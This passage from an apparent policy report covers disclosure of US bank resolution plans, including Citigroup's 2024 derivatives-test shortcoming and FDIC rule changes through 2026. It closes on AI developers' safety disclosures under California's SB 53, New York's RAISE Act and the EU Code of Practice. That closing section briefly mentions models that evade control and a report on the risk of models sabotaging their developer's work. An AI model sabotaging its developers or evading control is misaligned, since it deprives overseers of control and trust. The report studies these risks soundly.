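Chopra also doubted that any of the eight banks could go through an orderly bankruptcy. He questioned whether their directors would file in time and raised the possibility that the banks could cause severe damage before they filed. He was skeptical about financing too. He noted that the largest private loan ever made to keep a bankrupt company operating was just under $12 billion, while one of the eight had more than $650 billion in uninsured liabilities that creditors could withdraw quickly.

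The comparison is not quite fair to the parent-only strategy, which relies on money the group has already set aside. But it shows that if the group set aside too little, private lenders could not easily cover the shortfall. The strategy therefore depends on accurate estimates of what the subsidiaries will need, which Citigroup had trouble producing.

### The derivatives test

Citigroup opened its July 2023 public section with the statement that "Citi is confident that it can be resolved". The bank disclosed the 2022 shortcoming and its plans to fix it, then devoted a long chapter to "Why Citi Is Resolvable". The agencies published their own assessment 11 months later, after testing one of the capabilities the strategy depends on.

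If Citigroup's parent enters bankruptcy, the group's securities dealers will gradually wind down their derivatives and other trading positions. The cost of closing those positions depends on market conditions. Citigroup has to estimate how much capital and cash its subsidiaries will need after the filing. Regulators call these amounts the resolution capital execution need and the resolution liquidity execution need.

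As at JPMorgan, these estimates help determine when the parent files for bankruptcy. Citigroup says its main trigger goes off when the resources of the parent and an intermediate holding company approach the estimated needs of the subsidiaries. Suppose the subsidiaries will need $60 billion, but the bank's model estimates $45 billion. The parent might keep operating until about $45 billion is left, and its subsidiaries would then be $15 billion short.

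Citigroup wrote that its triggers were "dynamic" and that managers could change the underlying assumptions as markets and customers' behavior changed. The agencies tested a closely related ability by giving the bank a scenario that differed from the one in its plan and asking it to simulate unwinding its trading positions. The bank had to produce one set of results quickly and another after checking the figures through its usual controls.

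The results were poor. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) wrote to Citigroup that its forecasting tools could not incorporate updated scenarios and assumptions, and that unreliable data and weak controls had also contributed to "materially inaccurate calculations" of both needs. The agencies did not publish the size of the errors or say whether the estimates were too high or too low. An underestimate would be more dangerous, because it could lead the parent to file for bankruptcy too late.

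According to the letter, Citigroup had also shown in a separate test with altered conditions that it could manage its collateral, and the agencies thought its daily cash forecasting might work in resolution too. The derivatives test therefore undermined an important part of the bank's public account, but not all of it.

Even someone with access to the whole confidential plan might have missed this problem, because it appeared when the agencies changed the scenario and asked for new numbers. The agencies had announced in 2019 that they would focus on testing, and in 2022 that they would expand it. Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC and an FDIC director, had explained why in a statement (OCC, 2022): "Resolvability is about capabilities, not just passing a paper test."

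### Why Citigroup's plan received a shortcoming

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve agreed on what had gone wrong in the test but not on how serious it was. The FDIC considered the weaknesses a deficiency because of "their magnitude and impact", and determined that the plan was not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution. The Federal Reserve called them a shortcoming and did not explain why in the letter.

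Under the 2019 rule, a weakness that only one agency considers a deficiency is a shortcoming. The agencies announced that result for Citigroup on June 21, 2024 (Federal Reserve and FDIC, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024). Citigroup therefore did not have to submit a new plan within 90 days, and the agencies could not move toward penalties. The bank had until September 1, 2024, to send them a list of repairs with a timeline, and until its July 2025 plan to show that the repairs were complete. It also had to get independent confirmation that its controls worked and its estimates were reliable.

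Two FDIC directors published opposing explanations of their votes. Chopra, in *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, argued that Citigroup's unreliable and fragmented systems could prevent it from carrying out its plan. Hill (2024), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, replied in effect that supervisors were already dealing with the problem. The data weaknesses were longstanding, several enforcement actions covered them, and the bank was partway through a multiyear repair program.

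Hill's argument is stronger on what the agencies should do than on whether the plan was credible. A 90-day deadline would probably not have fixed data systems that the bank expected to spend years rebuilding, although the agencies could have set a longer one. But the test under section 165(d) is whether the plan is credible and would facilitate an orderly resolution, and a repair program still years from completion does not make the current plan work.

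The press reported the FDIC's position before the official announcement. InvestmentNews' *Citi's wind-down plan doesn’t make the grade, says FDIC* described a closed-door vote and noted that Citigroup could not face a penalty unless the Federal Reserve agreed. For the same reason, Market News' *Citi Under Fire From FDIC; Fed More Sanguine, Unlikely To Move Spreads* (2024) expected little effect on the bank's borrowing costs. These analysts, at least, cared more about the legal consequences than about one regulator's view that the plan would not work.

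Citigroup admitted in its *Citi Statement On 2023 Resolution Plan Submission* (2024) that it had needed to speed up its work on data quality and resolution planning. Its data shortcoming from the 2021 plan also remained open. The rule allowed the agencies to upgrade the shortcoming to a deficiency in 2024, but they did not, and it was still open two years later when the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) accepted the derivatives repairs. A bank's next filing is therefore not a firm deadline for fixing a shortcoming.

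### The other derivatives findings of 2024

Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase also received shortcomings in June 2024. According to Reg Report's *‘Shortcomings’ — and a ‘deficiency’* (2024), the agencies criticized all three banks' ability to carry out the derivatives portions of their strategies. The agencies had already faulted JPMorgan on this subject in April 2016, when its deficiencies included weak support for its plan to shrink its trading business. They accepted its fixes that December.

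The agencies found no weaknesses in the plans from the other four G-SIBs. In their 2025 plans, all eight also had to address what they would do if they entered bankruptcy with too little money and how they would obtain the approvals they needed from foreign governments.

The shared label made Citigroup's result easy to misread. *JPMorgan, BofA, Goldman, and Citi fall short in their ‘living wills’* (Kubzansky, 2024) opened by reporting that all four banks had a "shortcoming". This was accurate, but it didn't distinguish Citigroup's plan from the other three, which neither agency had rejected. Readers could find the difference in the agencies' announcement and in the letters to all eight banks, posted in *Agency Feedback Letters for 2024* (Federal Reserve, 2024).

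### The three insured banks that failed

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, each with more than $100 billion in assets, were the largest American banks to fail since 2008. The FDIC's insured-bank rule covered all three. The agency gave its account of the failures in the introduction to the next version of the rule, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024).

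| Bank | Failure | Insured-bank plan | What the FDIC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 10, 2023 | Filed a few months earlier; FDIC review unfinished | Created a temporary "bridge bank" while it looked for a buyer |
| Signature Bank | March 12, 2023 | None; first plan due in June 2023 | Created a bridge bank while it looked for a buyer |
| First Republic | May 1, 2023 | Filed a few months earlier; FDIC review unfinished | Sold the whole bank at once, to JPMorgan Chase |

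The plans were so recent partly because the FDIC had stopped collecting insured-bank plans in 2018 while it considered a new rule. It lifted this moratorium for banks with at least $100 billion in assets in January 2021, but the first new plans were not due until December 2022. The FDIC also allowed these banks to file streamlined plans that left out some of the content usually required.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed after depositors with more than the insured amount withdrew their money at unprecedented speed. The FDIC had no time to market either bank before it failed, and wrote that it also lacked important planning information that would have helped it market them afterward. Signature had never filed a resolution plan, but the FDIC lacked this information even for Silicon Valley Bank, which had filed one.

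First Republic's sale was more orderly, but its plan may not have been the reason. The bank met withdrawals for several weeks, which gave the FDIC time to find a buyer. The FDIC attributed the easier sale to this extra time and did not say the plan had helped. The FDIC also used its account of all three failures to justify a more demanding rule, so it had some reason to emphasize what the earlier plans lacked. It offered little evidence that better plans would have changed the outcome at Silicon Valley Bank, where the run took about two days.

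The public sections were even less likely to help. The FDIC's rule required a high-level summary of the bank's business and resolution strategy, but a prospective buyer needs details of loans, deposits and contracts. A resolution plan starts from the assumption that the bank has already failed, so the summaries were not designed to warn depositors either. Depositors could find Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses and reliance on uninsured deposits in its ordinary financial reports.

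The FDIC had also published no assessment that could confirm or correct the banks' own descriptions. It had not finished reviewing either plan, and it does not publish letters on insured-bank plans as the agencies do for section 165(d) plans. These failures are therefore evidence about plans that regulators had collected but not fully examined, and they do not show how a thoroughly tested plan would perform.

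The 2023 failures did not test section 165(d) either. The 2018 law and the 2019 rule had exempted Silicon Valley Bank's parent, so it had no section 165(d) plan when it entered bankruptcy a week after its bank failed. Under the old $50 billion threshold, it would have had to file one. The change in the law made no difference to Signature or First Republic, because neither had a parent holding company and section 165(d) would not have applied to them at any size.

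The government's response also differed from the one that section 165(d) plans are meant to make possible. The FDIC must normally choose the resolution that costs its insurance fund the least, which can leave uninsured depositors with losses. For Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, officials used an emergency exception to this rule to protect every depositor.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is a closer comparison for the US G-SIBs, because the agencies had published graded findings on its American plan. In December 2018, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2018) announced shortcomings in the plans of Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS. All four had weaknesses in how their American operations would communicate and coordinate with the foreign parent under stress. Credit Suisse also had trouble estimating how much cash its main American holding company would need in a resolution. The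 banks had until July 2020 to address these problems.

On March 19, 2023, after weeks of heavy withdrawals, UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse in a deal that the Swiss authorities arranged and backed with public guarantees. Credit Suisse's American companies did not enter bankruptcy, so no one used the bank's section 165(d) plan. The agencies had said in 2018 that they would prefer the whole group to be resolved in its home country, and the plan was essentially a fallback in case that did not happen.

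The rescue is therefore weak evidence about whether the American plan would have worked or whether the published findings had improved it, and better evidence about what officials do in a crisis. The Swiss authorities had prepared to resolve the whole group, which would have imposed losses on more of its bondholders, but chose a supported sale. Four months earlier, Chopra had warned that regulators might again rescue a large American bank to limit the damage from its failure. The Swiss decision makes his concern more plausible, though it does not prove him right about the United States.

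### The FDIC's 2024 rule for insured banks

On June 20, 2024, the day before the agencies announced the Citigroup result, the FDIC's board adopted a stricter insured-bank rule. It requires most large banks to update certain information in the years between full plans, and makes testing a regular part of the process. The FDIC also replaced its old standard for judging plans with a two-part test. A plan is not credible if it fails either part:

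1. **The strategy:** The bank's chosen strategy must give insured depositors timely access to their money, maximize the value of the bank's assets, minimize creditors' losses and address risks to the economy or financial system.
2. **The evidence:** The bank must support its information and analysis with capabilities and data that the FDIC can observe and verify, and with reasonable projections. It must also comply with the rule in all material respects.

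Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets do not have to propose a strategy, so only the second part applies to them. That part is also closer to what the agencies had tested at Citigroup. A bank with a sensible strategy can still fail if it cannot produce reliable figures. One commenter had asked the FDIC to reject plans only for fundamental problems, not for shortfalls in a bank's capabilities. The Citigroup test shows why that distinction is hard to maintain, since a parent that cannot estimate its subsidiaries' needs may not know when to file for bankruptcy.

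The rule kept the division between public and confidential sections but did not require the FDIC to publish its findings. Readers would still see only the bank's description of itself, whereas for a section 165(d) plan they could also read the official response.

Hill voted against the rule and, in a statement reproduced by Publicnow (2024), objected to "thumbs-up thumbs-down votes on entire plans". He also noted the FDIC's estimate that compliance costs would rise modestly for large banks outside the G-SIB groups, because the agency expected to test them more. Hsu, by contrast, warned in a statement released by the OCC (2024) that complacency about resolvability could lead to disorderly failures and a wider loss of trust in banks and their regulators.

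Hill's objection is stronger for insured-bank plans than for section 165(d) plans. An overall grade helps outsiders, who cannot read the full plan and may not be able to judge how serious each weakness is. But the FDIC sends its grade for an insured-bank plan only to the bank, which needs to know exactly what to fix and gains less from a single grade. The grade could still help the FDIC press a reluctant bank.

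## Clean reviews and the proposal to end one set of public summaries, 2025 to 2026

Travis Hill was running the FDIC when the largest banks filed their next plans in July 2025. In 2024 he had opposed both the agency's finding against Citigroup and its stricter rule for insured banks. Regulators reviewed the 2025 plans and, for the first time, found no new shortcomings at any US G-SIB. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to end the public sections of insured-bank plans.

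### The filings of 2025 and the letters of 2026

The agencies posted the public sections in two batches and sent their findings the following year:

| Filers | Plans due | Public sections posted | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight US G-SIBs and 56 foreign banks | July 1, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | May 22, 2026 |
| Five other American groups and 10 foreign ones | October 1, 2025 | October 23, 2025 | September 29, 2026 |

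The Federal Reserve (2025) announced the August batch together with the public sections of 12 insured-bank plans. In October, the Federal Reserve (2025) released a summary of an interim update from Capital One, which gave the public an account of the company's recent purchase of Discover before its next full plan.

The agencies took five weeks to post the July filings, compared with five days in 2015. But they issued both sets of letters with their findings within the joint rule's usual 12 months, which they had not done for Citigroup's 2021 plan.

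In a few sentences, the Federal Reserve's May announcement, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), said the agencies had found no shortcomings or deficiencies at the G-SIBs or the 56 foreign banks. It also said that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed the derivatives weaknesses found in their 2023 plans, but it did not mention that Citigroup's older shortcoming in data quality was still open. A reader who saw only the announcement would have thought the round was slightly cleaner than it was.

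The letters to the G-SIBs also contained fewer instructions than usual, according to *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar*, an analysis by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. In 2024 the agencies had told the banks to set up "assurance frameworks", procedures for testing their own capabilities and reporting the results. For the full plans due in 2027, the agencies asked most of the banks only to keep improving these frameworks and their strategies for a cash or capital shortfall, and to update their plans as markets and their own businesses change. The agencies also said they expected to do more testing.

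The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists individual letters to 14 of the 79 groups that filed: the eight G-SIBs, five foreign banks and American Express. The other 65 received one of three standard letters, and 53 of them, all foreign banks, received the same one. Outsiders can learn the official result from a standard letter, but probably not much about any particular bank.

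### Doubts about American Express

The 27-page public section of American Express's plan, *Resolution Plan* (2025), describes a preferred strategy and alternatives that "would allow for the resolution of American Express" without extraordinary government support or disruption to US financial stability. Eleven months later, the agencies wrote to the company that there was "significant uncertainty" about its plan. They doubted that the plan was feasible but found no deficiency in it or in the other 14 plans, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*. The title of the agencies' release announcing the letters, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026), does not mention their doubts about American Express.

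The agencies did not give American Express a shortcoming either, although significant uncertainty seems to meet the joint rule's definition of one. Outsiders therefore have no formal finding to follow up on when the company next files. Anyone counting only the formal grades would conclude that the agencies had fewer concerns about American Express in 2026 than about JPMorgan in 2024, when they criticized one part of JPMorgan's strategy.

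Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, voted against the letter as a member of the FDIC's board. *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) summarizes his reasons. He objected that the agencies were telling a bank that was not systemically important to address significant concerns, without detailing the concerns or explaining what would happen if the bank failed to address them. He said the agencies could still take more severe action after the next plan, and the company could probably protect itself best by making costly changes that did not suit its business. He thought it unacceptable even to raise the possibility of large-scale restructuring on the basis of such general comments.

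Banks had made much the same complaint to the GAO before 2016, and Gould was right that vague criticism is hard to act on. But not all of his remedies would make the process more open. He argued that the agencies do not have to send banks feedback unrelated to financial stability. If they had sent American Express none, the public would have had only the company's own claim that its strategies would work. He also wanted the agencies to stop requiring plans from companies with less than $250 billion in assets. That would not have helped American Express, which he acknowledged is large enough that the statute requires its plan.

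### Better plans or milder reviews

The banks may have fixed their plans, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. There is some evidence for both.

The main evidence that the plans improved is the derivatives repairs. Moore & Van Allen report that the agencies accepted these partly because the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors had confirmed that they worked. In 2024, before Hill took over the FDIC, the agencies had told Citigroup to get independent confirmation of its repairs, so relying on such confirmation is not clearly a sign of leniency. The G-SIBs also ran exercises in which they responded to a shortfall by speeding up asset sales, delaying payments that were not critical and drawing on backup sources of cash. The agencies credited them with "considerable effort" in finding obstacles to their strategies in foreign countries. The reviewers were still willing to criticize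 a plan in public, as they did in their letter to American Express.

The evidence for leniency is less direct, but there is more of it. Moore & Van Allen attribute the restrained letters to deregulation under the second Trump administration and staff shortages at the agencies, and note that the Federal Reserve's new supervisory principles encourage examiners to rely more on banks' internal checks. The FDIC also had a new chairman, Hill.

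The FDIC had also relaxed its reviews of insured-bank plans. In April 2025 it announced that it would assess the quality and thoroughness of each submission but not comprehensively verify the bank's capabilities. According to a memorandum by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026), a bank that responded to every content requirement was unlikely to receive a serious finding. This guidance did not apply to section 165(d) plans, but some of the same officials vote on both kinds of plan.

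Gould, a member of the FDIC's board, abstained from its vote on the May letters because he thought the agencies had not gone far enough in easing the process. In a statement released by the OCC, he called the letters "relatively benign compared to prior feedback letters" and wrote that the agencies had "treated a symptom of a flawed process but not the flaws themselves". He was describing how burdensome the letters were, which is not quite the same as how strictly the agencies had judged the plans, but he seems to have seen the milder letters as at least partly a change in the agencies' behavior.

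A third explanation is that the G-SIBs' 2025 plans were targeted plans, which are narrower than full plans. Regulators found new shortcomings at four or more banks in every round of full plans since 2017, but at only one bank across the two rounds of targeted plans. Five rounds is a small sample, but a clean result in 2025 was probably less of an achievement than one in 2023 would have been.

The banks probably did fix their derivatives problems, because the agencies had described specific faults and required specific evidence of the repairs. The lack of new findings is much weaker evidence that the plans had improved. The 2027 review should be more informative, since it will cover full plans and the agencies expect to test more capabilities. It would be even more informative if the agencies published what they tested and how each bank performed, as they partly did for Citigroup in 2024.

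### Gould's case against the section 165(d) process

Gould thought that further testing would have little value. He wrote that the failure of a G-SIB "will almost certainly not" go according to its plan, so the agencies should stop trying to eliminate that risk. Chopra had also doubted that the plans would work, but he concluded that the agencies should grade them more strictly. They disagreed about whether planning is useful when the plan is likely to be wrong. A bank may still benefit from the ability to estimate its subsidiaries' cash needs quickly, even if it fails in a way that no one predicted. This supports testing capabilities, but not writing long descriptions of one hypothetical failure.

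Gould also objected on legal grounds, calling the process "extralegal" in the OCC statement because the agencies had used feedback letters and guidance to introduce costly requirements without first inviting comment. His examples include the estimates of capital and liquidity needs in resolution that Citigroup had miscalculated, and the newer assurance frameworks. Outsiders who read a published letter learn of such a requirement only after the agencies have imposed it. Gould wanted a review of the accumulated guidance and more time between filings.

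### The FDIC's proposal for insured-bank plans

Gould was more satisfied with the FDIC's changes to its own rule. On June 25, 2026, the agency's board voted unanimously to propose a much shorter filing for insured banks, the ABA Banking Journal reported. The FDIC would call it a "resolution submission" because it would no longer contain a resolution plan. The table uses Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the 2024 rule with the proposal, except for the 45-day deadline, which comes from another law firm's summary, Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026).

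| Subject | 2024 rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | $50 billion or more in assets | $100 billion or more, with adjustments for inflation |
| Public section | Required | None |
| Strategy and failure scenario | Required from banks with $100 billion or more | None |
| FDIC's judgment | Whether the filing is credible | Whether it meets the rule's requirements "in all material respects" |
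| If the filing falls short | FDIC may require a new one | FDIC expects to identify the unmet requirements |
| Capabilities testing | At the FDIC's discretion | None under this rule |
| Approval by the bank's directors | Generally required | Not required |
| Updates between filings | Interim supplements, plus notices of major events | Notices of major events, within 45 days |

The proposal would remove more than half of the required content. The FDIC had already waived some of it in 2025, including the failure scenario, so the practical change would be smaller than it appears in the table. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the FDIC estimates that banks would save about $68 million in total, averaged over 12 years, and spend about half as much time on paperwork for each submission.

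The FDIC would also ask for some new information, in a fairly direct response to the bank failures of 2023. Banks would have to map their computer systems and give the times of day when they stop processing deposits and loans, because the FDIC has to know when it can halt or redirect payments after a failure. They would also have to describe the derivatives their subsidiaries hold, which complicated some of the FDIC's decisions in 2023.

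Testing would survive in a voluntary form. In a companion proposal, the FDIC offered large banks a discount on the premiums they pay for deposit insurance. A bank would earn half a basis point (0.005 percentage points) by filling an electronic data room within 48 hours with the documents a buyer would need. It would earn another half by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data. A premium is the bank's assessment base, roughly its assets minus its tangible equity, multiplied by its rate:

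annual saving = assessment base × reduction in rate

For a bank with a base of $200 billion, each half of the discount is worth $200 billion × 0.00005, or $10 million a year.

This may be enough to persuade many banks to take part. A bank would get at least four weeks' notice of the data room test and would have to provide everything on the list to pass. But a bank with poor records could decline the test and pay the higher premium, and such a bank's failure would be the hardest for the FDIC to handle. The 2024 rule instead lets the FDIC choose which banks to test.

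### Why the FDIC would end the public section

In its letter to banks about the proposal, the FDIC explained briefly that ending the public section reflected "the shift away from analyses and strategy generated by covered IDIs" (insured banks) and toward operational information it would use to prepare for a failure. The FDIC did not claim in the letter that the public sections had caused a run or revealed trade secrets.

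The reason makes sense for part of the public section. A bank that no longer writes a strategy cannot summarize one, and the public gains little from knowing when a bank stops processing loan payments each day. Some operational details, such as a map of the bank's computer systems, could also help an attacker.

But the public section also describes the bank's business, and the FDIC would still collect most of those facts. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, banks would have to list their material entities, describe their core business lines and foreign operations, and report the makeup of their non-deposit liabilities. They would also have to provide a chart of their legal entities, much like the one Americans for Financial Reform asked the largest groups to publish in 2013. The FDIC's reason does not explain why all of this should become confidential.

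The loss to the public would usually be modest, because these public sections were of little use in 2023 and the FDIC published no findings to check them against. If an insured bank belongs to a group that files a section 165(d) plan, the group's public section would still cover it to some extent. The loss would be greatest for a bank like First Republic, which had no parent company, because under the proposal such a bank would publish nothing about its resolution.

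Whatever the FDIC decides, its filing exemption means that there will be no new public sections from these banks in 2027.

### The debate over the proposal

Hill mainly argues that a bank is the wrong party to write the plan for its own resolution. Cleary Gottlieb trace this view to a speech he gave a month after Silicon Valley Bank failed, in which he said the FDIC and prospective buyers would decide how to sell a failed regional bank, whatever the bank had written beforehand. He later said that the 2024 rule "incorporated the wrong lessons" from 2023, particularly by emphasizing temporary bridge banks. Gould reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds, because Congress made the FDIC responsible for handling failed banks and he did not believe it should "outsource the very reason for its existence" to the banks. Some critics of the rule also argued that the FDIC lacked clear authority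 to issue it.

The European Union already has a system closer to this, in which resolution authorities write the plans using data and other material from the banks. An American version could produce better plans, since the FDIC has more experience of bank failures than any bank. But the FDIC would have to do the work that banks do now. It would also have to trust the data it received, and Citigroup's failed derivatives test suggests that this is risky. The proposed rule would let the FDIC ask a bank clarifying questions about its submission but not order a test.

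Comments were due on August 31, 2026. That day, Bautzer (2026), in *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, reported that the cuts had some support but concerns remained. In July, Sullivan & Cromwell had pointed out that the FDIC had not discussed the cybersecurity and privacy risks of the data access it was offering to pay for.

Gould wanted the FDIC to cut further. In the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026), he asked for comments on whether the remaining requirements were necessary. He singled out those on digital assets, which he feared a future administration could use to discourage banks from dealing in them. He also said he would seek changes to the FDIC's structure and staffing so that its officials had less incentive to expand resolution planning again.

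The FDIC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The first submissions will be due at least 270 days after a final rule takes effect.

### What would remain public

Section 165(d) plans would keep their public sections. The FDIC's proposal changes only its own rule, and Freshfields noted in July that the section 165(d) rule was "not being revised at this time". The agencies' letters on those plans would also remain public.

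This could change, since Hill wants to discuss the section 165(d) process with the Federal Reserve, and Cleary Gottlieb warned banks that the agencies might shift it toward operational information too. The FDIC's reason for ending the public section would be harder to apply to section 165(d) plans, because the statute requires each company to plan for its own orderly resolution, so the company would still have a strategy to summarize. But the agencies could remove the public section from these plans without new legislation.

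The FDIC also proposed on June 25 to let banks share its confidential supervisory information without prior approval when they have a business reason. The agenda for FDIC's *Board Meeting* (2026) lists this proposal as "Disclosure of Information". Banks might then find it easier to discuss the FDIC's comments with outside advisers, but they would not have to make those comments public. Gould, who voted at the same meeting to end the public sections of insured-bank plans, supported this proposal. In the OCC statement, he asked the FDIC to also permit disclosure "in the service of accountability and transparency".

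## What AI developers publish and withhold about safety, 2023 to 2026

AI developers began publishing safety documents in 2023, before any law required them to. California, New York and the European Union have since made rules about what they must disclose. Under all of these rules, the company writes the public version itself, and no regulator has to publish an assessment of it. Some of the most detailed outside assessments have come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, under agreements that let the companies remove confidential information.

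Developers use several kinds of document to describe risk:

- A safety framework states which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds.
- A system card describes a particular model at its release, including its safety tests and their results.
- A risk report assesses the risks that a developer's current models pose and gives the evidence for that assessment.
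- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power also write them.

### How publication began

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

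All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. Only eight specified when the company would stop developing a model. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches one threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

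In July 2025 Anthropic suggested turning the practice into law. Its two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a system card with each new model. They could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model, but they would have to "briefly" identify and justify each redaction in the public version. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations that a company did not correct within 30 days.

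Anthropic's proposal did not provide for any official to read the redacted text. Readers would know where something was missing and what kind of reason the company gave, but would have to trust that the reason was true. "Confidential business information" is also a broad category that could cover most of what a developer knows about its own models.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature adopted a similar approach two months later in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its disclosure duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The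 incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

A large developer must publish two things:

- **A safety framework.** It has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models that the company uses internally. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.
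- **A transparency report for each new model.** The company must publish this by the time it releases the model, and a system card can serve the purpose. The report has to summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes an injury, within 15 days. The law exempts both kinds of filing from public records requests.

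Legislators originally intended to make the internal-use assessments public. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments removed them from the public documents and replaced them with confidential summaries. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders. If it keeps its most capable model for its own staff, the law does not require it to tell the public anything specifically about that model.

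A company may redact from its published documents what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds are somewhat narrower than those in Anthropic's proposal, which also covered business information in general. The company must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

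SB 53 does not require anyone to decide whether a framework or report is adequate. The company must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million. But the framework only has to describe how the company sets its thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could comply fully. The law also does not give officials routine access to the redacted passages, although it requires the company to keep them, which would help the attorney general in an investigation.

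The redaction rule also does not require a company to explain what evidence it leaves out of a summary. A transparency report need only summarize the company's risk assessments, and omitting evidence from a summary is not redaction.

### New York's RAISE Act and federal action

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the revisions aligned the act with California's law.

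The public documents are therefore much the same as in California. The law firm Davis Polk says that companies may make redactions "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and that large developers must submit summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months. The revised act also appears to require companies to explain their redactions, as California does.

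The summaries go to the New York Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department has broad power to write rules and enforce the act, so New York could eventually require more than California does. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and help pay for the department's oversight. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but legislators dropped that requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes. An auditor would have had a reason to compare the public documents with the evidence behind them.

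In late 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to limit state regulation of AI, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It could not repeal them, since only Congress or the courts can override a state statute.

By October 2026, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone does not determine what those reviewers may publish.

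### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives a regulator much fuller access. The Code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing and following it. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and, for each such model, a report on its risks and safeguards. It gives both to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The company must submit the framework without redactions and may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. The Code, as quoted by METR, also requires the company to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The AI Office can therefore see in advance what the company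 would regard as a more dangerous model.

The public gets only summarized versions of the two documents, and only "if and insofar as" publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The Code does not require the company to mark or explain what it removed, so European readers have weaker rights in this respect than Californian readers.

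Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to request more information about a general-purpose model, run its own evaluation of the model, order the company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The Commission can use these powers when it considers a report inadequate, but it does not have to grade every report or publish its conclusions.

### How Anthropic has handled redactions

Anthropic has gone further than these laws require by letting METR read unpublished material and comment on it in public. The arrangement has changed several times.

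In a pilot report, Anthropic described the risk, as of summer 2025, that its models might sabotage the company's work. It redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Anthropic showed all the redacted text to METR, an outside organization, and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

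The risk report of February 2026 was harder to check in this way. Its table of contents lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any particular redaction, but the report depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic left out of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives examples such as Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how employees used its models. Anthropic summarized the survey results without publishing the underlying data, and METR did not review whether that was appropriate.

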